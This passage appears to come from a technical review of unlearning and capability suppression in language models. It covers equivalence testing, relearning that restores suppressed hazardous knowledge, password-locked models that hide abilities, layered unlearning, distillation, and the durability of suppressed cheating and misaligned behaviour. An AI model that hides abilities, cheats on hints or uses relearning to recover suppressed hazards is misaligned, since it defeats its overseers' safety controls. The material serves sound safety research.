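| MBPP | 44.8 | 44.2 | −0.6 | −7 to +6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.5 | 55.5 | −2.0 | −8 to +4 |
| HumanEval | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.7 | −14 to +7 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall of 0.037 amounts to six problems. For the 11 measures with a standard error, every difference was within 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two before they call a difference real. Tang and Khanna conclude that the term preserved general capability. That is a fair conclusion from the MMLU result, which makes a loss of more than a point unlikely. The HumanEval data are also consistent with a loss of 14 points, so the failure to detect a loss there does not show that there was none.

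A better calculation would narrow these intervals at no cost. The standard error for HumanEval is what one gets by treating the two scores as independent samples, although both models attempted the same problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each question:

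$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

Models tend to fail the same questions, so the last term is usually positive. If two models have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference. With right-or-wrong answers, the paired error depends mainly on the share of questions that only one model gets right. If that share were 15% on HumanEval, the interval would shrink to about −10 to +2 points, which still includes a serious loss.

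### What it takes to show that nothing important was lost

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer first declares a margin, such as 2 points, and then has to show that the true change is smaller. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions this takes:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the margin, written as a fraction, and $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of declaring them equivalent when their true accuracies are equal. On MMLU, compressed models typically differed from their originals on 14% of questions. At that rate, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. These are minimums, because any true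 difference in accuracy uses up part of the margin. A suppressed model may also disagree with its original more often than a compressed one does, which would require more questions.

The formula's stated 80% chance applies to a one-sided test of whether the score fell by more than the margin, which is usually what matters after suppression. Showing with the same chance that the score neither fell nor rose by more than 2 points takes about 3,000 questions, because both one-sided tests must succeed.

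Suppose a developer will accept a loss of up to 2 points and tests the original and suppressed models on the same 2,000 questions. The suppressed model gets 170 wrong that the original got right, and 150 right that the original got wrong. Its score is therefore one point lower, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That loss isn't statistically detectable, but the one-sided 95% confidence limit is a loss of 2.5 points, so the developer hasn't shown that the loss is within 2 points either. With 8,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error is 0.45 points. The loss is now detectable, and the confidence limit of 1.7 points is within what the developer agreed to accept.

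For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in Korean and English, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but every difference was within the declared margin of 10. A margin that wide would be of little use after suppression, since it would allow a loss of nearly 10 points on a retained task.

MMLU as a whole has enough questions to establish a margin of 1 point, but its individual subjects have too few. With 100 questions and the same 14% disagreement, the smallest margin the formula gives is about 9 points. Establishing a 2-point margin in each of the 57 subjects would take more than 120,000 questions in total. Small subjects can also appear to lose accuracy by chance. If every subject had 100 questions and true accuracy had not changed, the worst of the 57 would typically still fall by 8 or 9 points. A developer can instead choose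 a few neighbours of each target in advance and write enough questions for those.

Testing several retained tasks also takes more questions per task than testing one. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of confirming that nothing was lost, the chance that all ten do so is 11%.

A model's score can stay the same while its answers change. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. After suppression, the new errors may cluster around the targeted capabilities, while the new correct answers are spread across other subjects. Publishing the results for each question would let others check for this pattern. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited came with these results for the tests it relied on, or with a margin declared in advance.

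The comparison must also use the same scoring rules for both models. In one of Singh's checks, changing only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised the model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57%. Suppression can change how a model phrases its answers, so the program could miss correct ones and make the model look less able than it is. A developer who suppresses targets one after another should compare each new version with the original model, not just with the previous version. If five steps each lost 1.9 points, every step would be within a 2-point margin, but the final model would be 9.5 points worse than the original.

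## Whether suppressed abilities return, and whether they return together

Suppose a developer reduces a model's scores in virology, cybersecurity and chemistry to chance level and publishes the weights. A chemistry teacher then fine-tunes the model on school chemistry. The chemistry score will probably rise, because the new training teaches chemistry. The virology score might rise too, although the new training never mentions viruses. In that case, most of the virology knowledge was probably still in the weights, and a single mechanism was suppressing several abilities.

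### What a low score leaves open

A test score measures how a model responds to one kind of question. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes models that had learned facts in six languages. Unlearning in English alone left an average leakage of the facts across languages of 0.553. Unlearning in all six reduced it to 0.137, but the models produced gibberish more than five times as often.

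Models with equal scores can also retain different amounts of the suppressed ability. Das and Roy took models suppressed by several methods, all starting at about 40% accuracy on WMDP, and measured how quickly further training on the target restored their accuracy. Models suppressed with Das and Roy's method generally recovered more slowly than the others, but they say the method delays recovery rather than preventing it.

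One explanation, from the survey *SoK* (2025), is that a model unlearned by gradient ascent still recognises the forgotten material and withholds an answer when it appears. This would account for the mixed prompts described earlier, in which a forbidden question spoiled the answer to a permitted one. Probing the activations doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone either. A probe found little in the rank-limited networks at very low rank, but probes also do badly on models suppressed with RMU, whose knowledge other tests can recover.

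Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on some of the facts and test it on the rest. Since the retraining facts give no clue to the others, any large recovery must come from knowledge still in the weights. Their measure is

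$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of retraining.

For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% under gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, in versions that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on retained tasks. The rate is a share of the original model's accuracy and doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model guessing at random would have a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 79% of the accuracy above chance had returned.

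One version of the test comes close to measuring whether targets return together. Deeb and Roger sorted the MMLU subjects into ten categories with little shared information, made Llama 3 8B unlearn five of them, retrained it on four of those five, and tested it on the fifth, which also recovered. However, MMLU mostly tests facts, and Deeb and Roger say their method can't evaluate an ability such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

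The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, for which recovery was below 35% with two of the three methods. Many of the experiments described earlier unlearn facts about invented authors that were learned in the same way, so they may overstate how durable suppression would be for abilities from pretraining.

### Password-locked models

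In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Their experiment also tested joint recovery, with abilities instead of facts. They used *password-locked models*, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The five kinds of task were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and applying a series of simple invented functions.

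Most of the models were password-locked on only one kind of task. Fine-tuning on a few good answers, without the password, often restored most of the hidden performance, although restoring MMLU performance required a few hundred answers.

They also locked one model on programming and mathematics together. Without the password, its average accuracy across the two was about 5%. Fine-tuning on correct answers to either task alone raised the average to more than 25%, about as high as fine-tuning on both. Giving each task its own password didn't stop both abilities from returning together, although these locks were weaker from the start. Recovery across MMLU subjects was less even and depended on which group of subjects the model was trained on.

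When Greenblatt and colleagues left a subject out of the password-locking, the model still became weak at it without the password. Fine-tuning on that subject was not an especially effective way to unlock the others.

Password-locked models are an imperfect guide to models that have undergone unlearning. They still had to perform well when given the password, so the ability was certain to remain, and training had made the good answers unusually prominent. In a small experiment with the invented functions, models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. In newer password-locked Mistral models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability, according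 to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### The shared-inhibitor hypothesis

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest why suppressed material returns together. They suspect that unlearning leaves the knowledge of every target in place and adds one mechanism, an *inhibitor*, that blocks it in certain contexts. Relearning any one target would remove the inhibitor and so unblock all the others.

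*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a shared mechanism. The researchers made two models forget facts about a set of invented authors, then separately made them forget a different set and recorded how this changed the models' activations. Reversing that change in the models that had forgotten the first set restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. They calculated the change from English questions, but reversing it also restored answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish to varying degrees. Random changes of the same size restored much less. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the forgotten questions themselves to choose how strongly to reverse the change. The two sets of facts were also very similar, so a shared mechanism is less surprising than it would be for virology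 and hacking.

Suppressed abilities can return together without a shared inhibitor. By the first-order account given earlier, retraining on target B also lowers the loss on target A if their gradients overlap. The two explanations differ most for unrelated targets. If one inhibitor suppresses both virology and Lisp programming, disabling it by retraining on one would restore both, whereas the gradient account predicts little recovery in the other if their gradients are nearly orthogonal.

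In experiments with invented authors, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless later training on the same topic as the forgotten text with training on sentences of a similar form. Training on similar sentences consistently brought back more of the forgotten answers. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same topic brought back none. Two suppressed abilities that a model usually expresses in the same format could therefore return together, even if their subjects have little in common.

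### How Layered Unlearning works

Qian and colleagues try to make training create several inhibitors, so that removing one leaves others in place. *Layered Unlearning* divides the forget set into $k$ parts, called *folds*, and suppresses them cumulatively. At stage $i$ it computes

$$\theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k),$$

where $U$ is any unlearning method, the second argument is what the model should lose, and the third is what it should keep. With three folds, A, B and C, the stages are:

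| Stage | Suppress | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and general text |
| 2 | A and B | C and general text |
| 3 | A, B and C | General text |

Unusually, the model is trained to keep material that it must later lose. At stage 1, the inhibitor must block only A, not everything hazardous, because the model still has to keep B and C. Stage 2 can add an inhibitor for A and B together, and stage 3 can add one for all three folds.

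If relearning a fold removes every inhibitor that covers it, the order of suppression determines what returns:

| Relearned fold | Inhibitors that remain | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | B and C return |
| B | The one for A | C returns, A stays suppressed |
| C | The one for A, and the one for A and B | A and B stay suppressed |

On this account, the barrier works in only one direction. A developer would start with the ability whose return would do the most harm, because A, the ability suppressed first, is the best protected. But anyone who relearns A recovers all the suppressed abilities. The barrier could work in both directions if stage 2 produced an inhibitor for B alone.

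Unlike the sequences of requests described earlier, this method requires the developer to know every target at the start. In an ordinary sequence, the developer can't deliberately retain the later targets because nobody has chosen them yet.

### What layering achieved

Qian and colleagues began with two toy models. One classified points on a plane and had to unlearn two groups of points, A and B. Relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after Layered Unlearning. Layering did not protect B when A was relearned, since accuracy on B returned to 96% with layering and 93% without.

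The other toy model predicted sequences of three symbols, where layering limited recovery in both directions. Relearning either task recovered about three quarters of the loss on the other after ordinary unlearning, but only about a third after layering.

Under every unlearning method tested on the point classifier, relearning one group restored much less of the other when the groups lay in separate regions. The difference between targets matters because an inhibitor here is a pattern of changed weights, which affects both groups to the extent that they overlap.

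For the main experiment, Qian and colleagues split 735 WMDP questions at random into three folds. They applied RMU and SimNPO to Zephyr-7B with and without layering. The table gives percent accuracy on one fold after the model relearned another fold from multiple-choice questions.

| Relearned → tested | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 41 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
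| A → C | 45 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 54 | 42 |
| B → C | 46 | 50 | 54 | 40 |
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 52 | 42 |
| C → B | 39 | 34 | 48 | 45 |
| Average | 42.5 | 38.5 | 50.8 | 41.8 |

Layered RMU produced the predicted one-way barrier. Relearning C left accuracy on A at 26%, about chance, compared with 43% under plain RMU. But C recovered more with layering than without it, so layering reduced average recovery by only four points. Layering SimNPO reduced recovery in all six cases, by nine points on average. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 57% with plain RMU, layered RMU and plain SimNPO, and to 55% with layered SimNPO.

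The advantage of layering RMU nearly disappeared when the model relearned from ordinary text instead of questions. The average was 47.3% for plain RMU and 46.5% for the layered version. Layering still helped SimNPO, which averaged 50.5% without it and 41.7% with it. A developer who had tested Layered RMU only against relearning from questions would have overestimated its protection.

Some of the protection for fold A may also come from repeated suppression. Layered training suppresses A at all three stages, and under RMU it lowered accuracy on A to 15%, well below chance, before any relearning. Plain RMU left A at 27%. Measured from these starting points, relearning B raised accuracy on A by 16 points with layering and 14 without it. Qian and colleagues instead measure recovery from chance, which makes the layered figure 6 points. Training a comparison model to suppress A just as often, without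 retaining B and C, would help separate the two effects.

They ruled out the simpler design of giving each fold its own random vector. This made little difference by itself, even though the single vector that RMU uses for all folds looks like an obvious shared mechanism. Separate passwords had similarly failed to create independent locks.

Layering needs careful tuning at every stage, and with $k$ folds the model must learn to distinguish $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, though three abilities make only three pairs. Layering three folds takes about as much training as the repeated joint runs described earlier. A bigger limitation of the evidence is that the folds were random samples of the same questions. Virology and cybersecurity are easier to tell apart than random folds, which could make separate inhibitors easier to create, but it might also mean that after ordinary unlearning, less of one returns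 when the other does.

### Training a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one

If suppression only inhibits the knowledge without removing it, a developer could copy the model's behaviour into a network that never had the knowledge. One way to do this is *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce another model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the choice of student matters.

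In one study, researchers trained small models, with about 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a model of the same size on English alone to represent the ideal result of unlearning. When they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one, its outputs became almost identical, even on Korean text. Yet it relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The researchers found the same contrast in arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

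Developers don't normally have an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the target with an existing method and distilled the result into a fresh network. This slowed relearning with all three methods they tried, in some cases almost to the level of a model trained on filtered data. But flaws in the suppressed model carry over to the distilled one. In arithmetic, distillation worked less well after RMU, which left the suppressed model with 62% accuracy on retained problems and 6.8% on the targets, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

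Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student is a new network. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

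UNDO's gain was smaller in a realistic test. With Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning on both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining text.

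Distillation may suit several targets better than layering does, because a student that never acquired the abilities has none hidden behind an inhibitor. Relearning chemistry should therefore restore virology only as far as chemistry training teaches it. The developer could suppress every target first and distil once, but a target added later would require another distillation. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether relearning multiplication alone brought back division.

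Distillation also doesn't prevent a model from learning the target again from scratch, any more than GRAM or DETER did.

### Whether suppression lasts through ordinary training

Many people fine-tune a published model without wanting to restore what its developer suppressed. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) tests what such training does to suppressed behaviours. These are tendencies rather than abilities, and the original models mostly lacked them until the researchers trained them in.

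One behaviour was cheating, in which the models learned to follow a planted hint to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues then suppressed this in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on honest answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, rewarded correct answers. Their own method, PEARL, adds practice at recovering from mistakes by starting some attempts partway through a dishonest answer and rewarding the model for finishing correctly.

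They next trained each model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating. The table shows how often, in percent, a hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 → 11.1 | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 → 12.4 | 74.8 → 5.2 |
| PEARL | 2.0 → 4.1 | 1.6 → 4.0 |

In the larger model, unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate under every method, but the rate stayed far below the cheating model's 70.3%. Each test had only 200 questions, so a rise of two points is only a few extra errors, although the figures are averages over three runs. GRPO had failed completely on the smaller model, but the later training removed most of the cheating. Ordinary training can therefore weaken an unwanted behaviour as well as revive it.

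Training on new examples of cheating brought back more of it. After 2,000 examples, the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B was 21.8% with PEARL, 35.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% with GRPO. But in Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL after the same number of examples.

The other behaviour bears more directly on whether suppressed targets return together. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code had made it give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then changed these rates very little. But 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% with GRPO, while PEARL stayed below 2%. Training in one narrow field had brought back misbehaviour in many others, and the amount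 that returned depended on the method used to suppress it.
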